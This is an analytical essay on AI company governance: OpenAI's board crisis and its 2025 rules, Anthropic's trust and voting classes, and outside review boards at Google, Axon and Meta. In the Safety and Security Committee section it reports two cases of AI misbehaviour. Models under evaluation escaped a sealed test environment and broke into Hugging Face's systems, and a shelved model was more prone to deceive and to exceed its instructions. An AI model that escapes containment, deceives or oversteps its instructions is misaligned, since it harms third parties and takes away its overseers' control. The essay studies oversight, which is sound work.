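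The directors testified mostly about Altman's honesty. McCauley listed complaints from senior managers, lies and resistance to oversight, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Murati also testified that Altman did not always tell the truth.

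The four directors who removed Altman were not obviously a faction either. Sutskever recalled that an article Toner published in October 2023 praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board. Weeks after the article appeared, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

Concern about candour therefore seems the better explanation of why these four people agreed, but the testimony came more than two years later, and a director can defend a dismissal for dishonesty more easily than one over a disputed forecast. Complaints about dishonesty and about safety also overlap. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. A director who believed this would object to both the lie and the danger, and a board that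 can't rely on its chief executive's word has no good way to estimate the risk of a release.

Musk had asked for Altman's removal among other changes, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict is little evidence of whether the directors were right in 2023.

### The rules adopted in October 2025

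In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to object in return for commitments. OpenAI separately agreed with Microsoft that an expert panel would verify any OpenAI claim to have reached artificial general intelligence.

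| Decision | Who can make it | Known rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | the nonprofit's board | no other shareholder has a say |
| Remove a company director | the nonprofit's board | a board vote |
| Remove a company director | the shareholders | two-thirds of the vote, and at most one-third of the board in twelve months |
| Dismiss the chief executive | the company's non-employee directors | two-thirds |
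| Halt the release of a model | the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | voting rule not published |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the appointment power and the committee's powers. The shareholders' power of removal is in the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, analyses the certificate in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

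Shareholders can remove no more than one-third of the company's board in twelve months, which is a rate limit on how much of the board they can change. The board had nine voting members after two additions in July 2026, so shareholders could remove three of them in a year. Removing five, a majority, would take more than twelve months, and the nonprofit would choose all the replacements. Staggered terms, under which only some seats come up for renewal each year, have a similar effect.

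The two-thirds threshold for shareholders is also hard to reach without the nonprofit, which held 26% of the common equity at the time of the restructuring. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds without it. That percentage would fall if the company issued new shares to others, for example in a public offering.

But a cap that slows a takeover can still permit enough change to decide a single vote. Suppose six of the eight non-employee directors are ready to dismiss the chief executive, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Shareholders who support him could remove three of the six. Only three of the remaining five would then favor dismissal, one short of the four needed. The directors could prevent this by voting first, since a board can meet much faster than shareholders can.

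The cap does not apply to the nonprofit's board. A similar cap would not have prevented the events of 2023, because Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats and their removal changed exactly one-third of the board.

### How many votes it takes to dismiss Altman

The two-thirds rule for dismissing the chief executive attracted attention in May 2026, when David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk, gave evidence about it. According to his analysis, as summarised in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), the old rule required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, while the new one requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but which thresholds the bylaws set is a question of fact, not opinion.

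| Date and rule | Directors who vote | Votes needed | Refusals that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023, majority of the nonprofit's board | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2023, majority of the nonprofit's board | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| November 2023, had the 2025 rule applied | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| May 2026, under the 2025 rule | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| After July 2026, under the 2025 rule | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all employees in 2023, so the 2025 rule would have left the decision to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. All three were in favor, and two votes would have been enough without Sutskever's.

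The new rule also made little difference at first. In May 2026 the company had seven voting directors, and Altman was the only employee among them. Two-thirds of the other six is four votes, the same as a simple majority. The old rule would have been harder to satisfy, because it would have required five of the nonprofit's eight directors, with Altman counted among the eight.

Drecksler's article says that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job. That is right only if Altman votes, which would make the threshold five out of seven. If he is excluded, as the rule's wording suggests, he needed three other directors.

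The discrepancy disappeared in July. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports the appointment of David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. The board now has eight non-employees, and dismissing Altman takes six of their votes whether or not he has a vote. A simple majority of the eight would be five. The two appointments raised the number of votes needed by two, while the number of allies Altman needs to block dismissal stayed at three.

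There may be a way around the threshold, since the nonprofit can remove company directors. After its latest appointment, in September 2026, the nonprofit's board has eleven members, if nobody else has left. Suppose six of them want to dismiss Altman: the two who sit only on that board and four who also sit on the company's. Those four are two votes short on the company's board. The memorandum with California does not specify what majority the nonprofit's board needs to remove company directors. If a simple majority is enough, the six could remove two of the four opposing non-employee directors, and four votes out of six would then be enough to dismiss Altman. In that case, the two-thirds rule would slow down a majority of the nonprofit's board but not stop it.

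### The Safety and Security Committee

Directors who worry about a particular model do not need to dismiss anyone if they can stop the model, which is the job of the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and cannot be a director of the company, but he can observe the company's board meetings. On safety and security, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

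The memorandum gives the committee two powers that imply different defaults when its members are split. One is an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If that means a release needs the committee's approval, a split committee blocks the release. The other is authority to require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. If the committee has to order a halt, the release goes ahead when members are split. OpenAI has published neither the contract that sets out the approval right nor the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell which default applies.

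The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", that requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The quoted passages do not name the models or give the dates or lengths of the delays. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

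A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

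It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. The episode shows a gap in the committee's power over releases, because the models did the damage before the company had released them. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, but a test continues unless someone stops it, and part-time directors can't stop a test they haven't heard about. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

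In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attributes the explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objects that a private company should not make it. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model, but it is weak evidence of the committee's influence because it is unclear whether the committee ordered the hold, approved it or merely heard about it.

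That month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. Christiano is a well-known researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. On the company's board, he is only a non-voting observer. The agreement with California required a nonprofit-only director in addition to Kolter within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano announced his appointment on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The agreement calls for "at least one current NFP director", which might mean someone already serving in 2025, but Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to appoint a newcomer.

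Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He warns that these figures are subjective and do not come from a precise model. They also cover AI development as a whole, so we cannot infer from them how he would vote on any one release. Still, they place him well towards the cautious end of opinion. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report on the appointment, says the committee has the final say on new models. If so, Christiano will have more influence on the committee than on the nonprofit's full board, where nine of the eleven members also sit on the company's board.

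### Is two-thirds too high?

A simple majority can depend on one person who changes his mind over a weekend, as it did in 2023. Under the current rule, six of eight outside directors must agree, so a dismissal would need support well beyond one group of friends or one view of AI. The change has some benefit for employees, customers and investors in a company that The Philadelphia Inquirer valued at $852 billion. Restricting the vote to non-employees is a further improvement because Altman can't vote to keep his own job, and the decision no longer depends on a subordinate who may fear him or want to replace him.

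However, the rule protects the person the board is supposed to oversee. Three loyal directors out of eight can keep a chief executive in office after the other five have lost confidence in him. Chief executives also influence who sits on the board. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave the board in October 2023, and Altman still has a vote on the nonprofit's board, which makes the appointments. Both directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain describes as a possible conflict of interest.

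Drecksler mentions that the share of S&P 500 companies with supermajority rules fell to just over one-third by 2024, and that most governance organisations regard such rules as a tool of entrenchment. The comparison is loose because supermajority rules in public companies usually apply to shareholder votes on matters such as amending the charter.

A more direct objection comes from the complaint that started the 2023 dispute. Schizer testified that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from a chief executive. A board insists on better information mainly by threatening dismissal, and that threat is weaker when five votes out of eight aren't enough to carry it out. The chief executive already has a strong informal defence, because future boards will remember the letter from 700 employees.

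This objection deserves more weight than the case for the rule, because dismissing a chief executive is an act of oversight, and the chief executive stays if the vote fails. Removing directors, however, changes who controls the board. In 2023 the same four directors did both. A charter could let a simple majority of non-employee directors dismiss a chief executive but require more votes to remove a director.

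### Notice, waiting periods and quorums

Other rules would have affected the 2023 vote more than a two-thirds threshold.

| Rule, had it applied on 17 November 2023 | Likely effect on Altman's removal |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all six directors | passes with four votes |
| Two-thirds of non-employee directors | passes with three votes out of three |
| Three-quarters of all six directors | fails, because it needs five votes |
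| Quorum of five directors | passes, because five attended |
| Majority of nine seats, counting empty ones | fails, because it needs five votes |
| A week's notice to every director | uncertain, since one changed vote would stop it |
| Immediate suspension, with a second vote after a week | suspended at once, then probably reinstated |

Four of the six board members supported removing Altman, and a fifth vote would have had to come from Altman or Brockman. Requiring more than four votes would therefore have made the removal impossible rather than just harder.

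A quorum rule, which sets how many members must attend before a body can act, would have done little to protect Altman, because he and four of the other five directors attended the meeting that dismissed him. A quorum of five would have blocked Brockman's removal minutes later, when only four directors attended, but a quorum that high lets any two of six members block a decision by not attending. Counting votes against all nine seats, including the three vacant ones, would have prevented Altman's removal and removed the advantage of waiting for resignations. It would also have rewarded Altman for leaving the seats empty, a serious drawback on a board that could not agree on appointments.

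Notice would have given the directors time to check their evidence. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, but did not check it with the colleague who had told her, and he did not ask the lawyer who featured in the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. He later said that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports that trial witnesses blamed bad legal advice, while outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. A week's notice would also have let the directors choose a successor who wanted the job and find out how the staff would react.

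The objection to advance notice is the reason Sutskever gave for his secrecy. A chief executive who learns of the plan can pressure the directors or their sources, and Altman needed to change the mind of only one of the four directors. If the board suspects the chief executive of hiding a dangerous model, a week's notice also gives him a week to release it.

Suspension avoids most of this problem. A majority could immediately suspend the chief executive and appoint an interim replacement, but the suspension would lapse unless the board confirmed it a week later. All directors would keep their seats in the meantime. Had the board done this in 2023, the staff would probably still have revolted and Sutskever would probably still have changed sides. The second vote would then have been three to three, so the suspension would have lapsed and Altman would have returned without anyone having to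 resign from the board. A suspension could also do lasting harm if customers or staff left during the week, but the 2023 removal carried the same risk.

OpenAI already accepts a waiting period for other decisions. The nonprofit must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights over the company. The period starts only when the notice is complete. The requirement gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. It does not cover dismissing the chief executive or removing directors.

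## Anthropic's trust, founders and directors: control split between separate votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides control among groups that vote separately. A trust elects most of the directors, the seven co-founders are about to receive a slim majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and employees will vote on a few specified questions. A faction that wins one of these votes may still lose another, whereas at OpenAI in 2023, four members of a single board removed the chief executive in an afternoon.

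The rules appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), an amendment on 2 November updated the financial results. The October prospectus is preliminary, so Anthropic can still change the terms before the sale.

### Who votes on what

| Class | Holder | Votes on | When it ends |
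|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | electing and removing four of the seven directors | no expiry date |
| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven co-founders | general shareholder matters and the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | after 90 days with fewer than three founders |
| A | the public, the founders and other investors | the same matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9% | no expiry date |
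| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | for any holder who joins a rival |
| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | nothing, unless the law requires a vote | becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

Classes T, F and E carry votes but no right to profits. The founders' 50.1% stays the same no matter how many Class A shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. But that vote has no effect on the trust's four directors, who make up a majority of the board.

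The trust is a "purpose trust", meaning it exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. It gained its power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, though Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors and give advice. The company must also warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently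 capable model to someone else, which gives them time to approach the directors they chose.

### The empty seat and the casting vote

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted six directors in early October. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, held the two seats that common shareholders fill. Yasmin Razavi held a seat for investors with preferred shares. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. Once the company goes public, holders of Class F and Class A shares will together elect the Amodeis and a third director. Anthropic had not yet named that director in its draft prospectus, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

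The vacancy matters because the chief executive can break a tie, provided that he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Suppose that the trust's directors all want to hold back a model and the others all want to release it:

| Trust's directors voting | Other directors voting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | held |
| 3 | 3 | tie, so the chief executive releases it |

One resignation therefore moved the final say from the trust's directors to the chief executive. The trust can reverse this by filling the seat, as loops urged. Even then, the board will tie again if one of the trust's four directors abstains or misses the meeting.

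A casting vote is quick and guarantees a decision, but the chief executive holds it, and the board's job includes overseeing him. With six directors, a proposal he supports needs three votes, while one he opposes needs four. He would presumably have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal. If he could not vote, the trust's three directors could dismiss him by three votes to two. If he could vote but not break a tie, the motion would fail on a three-to-three split. These rules come from the certificate of incorporation in force before the offering, and loops expected Anthropic to amend it again, so the casting vote may not last.

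Management may also influence who joins the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, says Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees still make the final choice for their four seats.

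### When the founders cannot agree

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders.

| Founders remaining | Votes that make a majority | Refusals that prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so this rule will matter mainly when a founder abstains, when there are several candidates for a seat, or after a founder leaves. Ya Libnan lists quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares and being removed for cause as the ways a founder loses membership, and does not list disagreeing with the others. But if four of the seven oppose a merger and one of the four resigns in protest, the remaining six split evenly and the decision passes to the other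 shareholders.

Suppose 70% of Class A votes favor the merger. If a majority of the founders opposes it, the merger gets only 35% of the total vote (70% of 49.9%) and fails. If the founders are evenly split, their votes are divided 70 to 30 like the Class A votes, and the merger gets 70%, the same result as if Class F did not exist. If their votes counted as abstentions instead, a motion that needed a majority of all votes could never pass when the founders were split, because the other shareholders have only 49.9%.

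This rule always resolves a deadlock without giving any individual a casting vote. But it favors founders who agree with the investors, because their position wins if the founders fail to reach a majority. If investors are generally keener on growth than the founders, a split among the founders will tend to favor growth.

The founders would still have some influence as ordinary shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. If they split about evenly on a vote, their own shares would largely cancel out. Dario Amodei has some extra votes because two charities have given him irrevocable proxies over their shares, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

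### How long a new majority would have to wait

Once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, and one group will come up for election each year. Companies once widely used staggered boards like this to fend off hostile takeovers.

With seven directors, the groups would have three, two and two members. Suppose the trust's share is also gone, and a new majority of shareholders wants to replace the whole board with people who think AI risk is overblown. In the first year they win two or three seats, which is not enough for control. In the second year they win at least two more, which gives them four or five. They therefore gain control about a year after their first win. If they lose their majority during that year, they have at most three seats. If the board required six votes for a decision, they would need all three election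 cycles.

The delay protects a bad board as well as a good one. KSL notes that most large American companies have switched to electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

Staggered terms would have less effect while the trust survives. Shareholders then elect only three of the seven directors, so they cannot win a majority however many elections are held. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, and if it keeps that power after the board is divided into three groups, it could replace all four at once without waiting for their terms to end. The three-group rule also does not apply while the founders' share exists, which may be when Anthropic makes its most dangerous decisions.

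### Who can overrule the trust

According to the cover of the prospectus, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Anthropic's directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The main dispute about the trust since Anthropic created it has been what those exceptions are.

Earlier documents let holders of 75% of the relevant shares change the trust without its consent. The threshold later rose to 85%, which reduced the share needed to block a change from just over 25% to just over 15%. Changing the trust's powers in the company's certificate also required approval from three-quarters of the directors. On a board of five that meant four votes, so two of the trust's three directors could have blocked the change.

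According to a post by loops, the certificate no longer contained a shareholder override by October 2026. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only with the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. In the same post, loops infers that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Rijo reports that Anthropic published the agreement three weeks later as an exhibit to the prospectus.

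Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This doesn't necessarily contradict loops, who was describing the company before the offering, while Mowshowitz was describing the company after it. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported in September that the employees' stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, which fits Mowshowitz's reading.

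If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to insiders. Critics originally worried that investors would abolish the trust to increase profits. Investors could no longer do that, but four founders could if they persuaded enough employees. The number of employees required matters a great deal, and Mowshowitz's summary doesn't include it. The founders might win a bare majority in the week after an alarming event. A requirement of 85%, or of two votes some months apart, would be much harder to meet in a hurry.

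There are good reasons to have some override. Anthropic has described the trust as an experiment, and nobody could correct a failed one if the trustees had to consent to every change. Fortune (2026) describes a law paper that counts the investors' power to end the trust as an advantage over OpenAI's old structure. One critic told Fortune that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, could do as they liked however much they damaged its owner, Unilever. He thought OpenAI's nonprofit directors had been in the same position before the restructuring. The case for an override is weaker if the people who can end the trust are the executives it is meant to check, together with their staff.

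### The trustees

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer. The newest trustee is the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Turnover is high. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that it had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, but Lichtenberg's October list of trustees no longer included him.

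Trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors. If they decide by simple majority, three of the five could replace the other two with allies, and one faction could hold every seat within a year, with no outside vote and no limit on how quickly seats turn over. With four trustees in office, a two-two split could leave the fifth seat empty.

The case for letting trustees choose each other is that anyone else who might choose them has a stake in the result. Investors would tend to choose trustees who share their interest in profit, and trustees chosen by executives would be poor judges of those executives. Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, and they own no shares. But the trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duties, and its designers therefore gave stockholders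 a right to enforce it. That makes the trust somewhat less independent of investors than it first appears.

The criticism that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety is harder to answer. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields, but none of the four is best known for work on it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) defended the choice by saying that AI may transform the economy, and Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate the effects on workers.

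If a director told the trustees that a model was too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagreed, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe. Without expertise of their own, they would depend on what the company's staff told them. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Still, generalists may be good at choosing directors, and a trust made up of safety researchers might itself be one faction.

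The complaint about secrecy is somewhat weaker now that the prospectus has appeared. In early October, loops asked for the trust agreement and a "Voting Agreement" that might bind the trust's choice of directors. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called the Voting Agreement.

### If trustees, founders and investors disagreed about AI risk

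Suppose Anthropic has finished a model. The trustees put the chance that it leads to catastrophe near 10%, and the investors put it near 0.01%. The founders' estimate is in between, but they want to release the model. It will be released by default, because executives run the company and the trustees have no vote on models. To stop the release, the trustees must persuade their four directors to order a hold, or replace them with people who will. The hold would pass by four votes to three if all four seats were filled and all four directors voted for it.

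The founders would then need employees' votes to overrule the trust. Employees might well side with the trustees, since Mills reported that some of them had doubts about the strongest models, but OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023. A formal vote is at least a better way to consult employees than a mass threat to resign, because they can oppose the founders and keep their jobs. But those who have already left for a rival cannot vote, and they may include the people who were most worried.

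The opposite disagreement is just as plausible, given who the trustees are. Suppose the founders want to stop training new models, and the trustees think this is an overreaction that will let less careful rivals take the market. The default now favors caution, because the chief executive can stop the training himself. But the trust's four directors could replace him and resume it. The founders' 50.1% would not help him, since it does not elect those four, so the founders could win only by persuading the employees. A trust designed to protect Anthropic's mission from commercial pressure would then be overruling the people most afraid of the technology.

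Investors would lose any vote in which most of the founders opposed them, but they can apply pressure in other ways. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the directors held back a profitable model for a year, the company might miss the targets and would still have to pay for most of the computing power.

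## Outside AI review boards: Google, Axon and Meta

Google, Meta and the police-equipment maker Axon have each set up a board of outsiders to review how the company uses technology, and each wanted members with differing views. These boards hold no shares and cannot dismiss a chief executive. A company has to follow its board's decisions only if it has promised to, and only Meta made that promise.

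### Google's council closed before it could vote

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI. Google planned to hold four meetings a year and publish a summary of the discussions, according to Schuett and colleagues. The members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Employees petitioned Google to remove James because of her opinions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

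A different voting rule could not have saved Google's board, because the board never reached a vote. Google had chosen people with different opinions without checking whether its staff or the other members would accept them. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a formation committee with enough time and expertise appoint the first members. Meta did something similar when it worked with its Oversight Board's co-chairs to recruit most of the first members.

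Meta also warned that people would object to some members. TechYes quotes Brent Harris, then Facebook's governance director: "Almost any person on the planet may not like one or two people" on the board. He called this a feature. That argument is easier to make for a large board, since two people are a tenth of a twenty-member board but a quarter of an eight-member one.

A larger board would not have answered the critics' main complaint against James, however, which was that appointing her at all made her opinions respectable, not that she might win votes. An AI company could face the same protest if it appointed someone who calls extinction risk a fantasy, or someone who wants to shut the company down. If it wants both on its board, it should probably tell its staff why before it announces the names.

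### Axon ignored an eight-to-four vote

Axon makes Taser stun guns. In spring 2022 its AI ethics board considered a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers and voted eight to four against it, according to the statement that nine members published when they resigned. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools. It had not consulted the board about that plan. The nine resigned within days and Axon halted the project. (Schuett and colleagues give the board eleven members, one fewer than the votes cast. Their figure probably dates from the board's 2019 report.)

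Eight votes out of twelve is two-thirds, the share OpenAI now requires to dismiss its chief executive. Axon's board could only advise, so a higher or lower threshold would have made no difference. The company could go ahead even if the board objected or gave no opinion.

Eight members had voted against the trial but nine resigned, so unless the membership changed in between, at least one person who had not voted against it also left. Putting drones in schools went well beyond a police trial, and a member who liked the trial could still object to learning of the larger plan so late. By bypassing the board, Axon united members who had disagreed about the trial.

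### When resigning works

Members can resign if the company ignores them or their colleagues outvote them. Resigning does some damage to the company's reputation and may encourage employees to protest as well. Resignations at Axon seem to have helped stop the drone plan, although the plan had also attracted a lot of outside criticism.

Members who resign also give up their votes. Suppose the four cautious members of the nine-member body resign in protest at a release, leaving three sceptics and two swing members. If decisions need a majority of the members in office, the sceptics can now pass anything by three votes to two. A minority that resigns after losing a vote therefore leaves the company with a more agreeable board. Resignation works better for a majority that the company has ignored, because its departure leaves the company without a credible board.

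Board members can also use resignation only once. In late 2022 Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". The critics on the earlier board were gone, and Axon still decided what to show their successors.

A threat to resign is more believable from someone with little to lose. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, a member who resigned gave up about $15,000 a year. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. They must also give sixty days' notice, which gives Meta time to respond before they leave.

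### How Meta's Oversight Board decides a case

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Oversight Board (2026) had 20 members in July, from a variety of political, cultural and professional backgrounds. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) and the more detailed Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) set out the procedure:

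1. A committee selects the case by majority vote. A majority of the full board can overrule the committee.
2. Staff assign five members to a panel, at random as far as availability allows. At least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects.
3. The panel meets in private and tries to reach consensus. If it fails, three votes decide. All five must take part and nobody may abstain, so the panel cannot tie on whether a post stays up.
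4. The panel drafts a decision with reasons, including any dissenting view.
5. Every member of the board receives the draft and can comment on it. A majority can send the case to a new panel.
6. The board publishes the decision without the panelists' names, and Meta must carry it out.

The fifth step matters most for a divided board, because a small random panel can easily have a different majority from the full board. Suppose eight of the 20 members belong to one faction and twelve to another. If staff drew five-member panels purely at random, the smaller faction would have a majority on about 30% of them. The larger faction can respond by ordering a new panel. If staff also drew that one at random from all 20 members, the chance that the smaller faction would control both panels is about 9%.

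The majority can reject a panel's draft in this way but cannot write the decision itself. This limits the majority's power, but only weakly, because the bylaws' section on board review doesn't cap the number of new panels. A majority could keep asking for new panels until it got one it liked.

The full board's check has gaps. Eleven of the 20 members make a quorum, and normally only a majority of those present must agree, so six members might be able to send a case back. The board can call a remote meeting with two days' notice, or less in an emergency. In urgent cases, which the board must finish within 30 days, the panel decides without a vote of the full board. These are the cases where a mistake may do most harm, and the smaller faction's chance of controlling the result goes back up to 30%.

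A tie in the full board has opposite effects on case decisions and policy advice. If members split ten to ten on sending a case to a new panel, there is no majority for doing so, and the draft decision apparently stands. An opinion advising Meta on a general policy needs majority approval, so a ten-ten split blocks it. The co-chairs then decide whether the same panel should try again or a new one should start over.

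Random panels suit a body with many similar cases. The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, enough for the panels that happen to favor a faction and those that happen to oppose it to roughly balance out. A body that decides on two or three AI models a year could not rely on this, and one unrepresentative panel might approve a release that nobody can undo. Such a body would do better to have all its members vote on releases and use panels for routine work such as reviewing test plans.

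The timetable would also need to change. The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the board then aims to decide it within another 90. Meta's own decision usually stays in force in the meantime. The delay often does only modest harm when the case concerns a post, but six months would be far too long if a company had already released a dangerous model.

### Minority views without names

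The Cato Institute describes a decision about two posts that criticised transgender people's presence in women's bathrooms and sports. The majority left the posts up, while a minority would have taken them down. The minority's view got nearly as much space in the decision as the majority's. This is one contentious case, so it is weak evidence of how often the members split.

Members on the losing side can record their dissent instead of resigning. If the harm they predicted happens, the next panel can look up their argument. The company can also see from the dissent that the decision was close, and a sensible company might then watch the results more carefully.

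The bylaws withhold the panelists' names for their safety. Anonymity may also make it easier for a member to vote against her usual allies, because nobody outside can accuse her of betrayal. But readers can't tell whether the same people dissent every time, so they can't see whether the board has factions. Anonymity might not last on an AI board with a handful of well-known members, because most people in the field could guess who wrote a dissent that put the chance of catastrophe at 15%.

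Members may comment publicly on decisions only through joint statements, which include all the views from the deliberations. This prevents the two sides from continuing their argument in the press, but dissenters depend on the published text to represent them fairly.

### Keeping a board balanced

When the Oversight Board's first members, who were chosen for balance, leave, the remaining members vote on their replacements. A candidate needs a majority of the board, and the managers of the company that administers it then make the formal appointment. Members can be removed only for breaking the code of conduct. Two-thirds of the other members (13 of 19 on a board of 20), the managers and the trustees must all agree. Schuett and colleagues recommend similar protection so that nobody can expel a member for how she voted.

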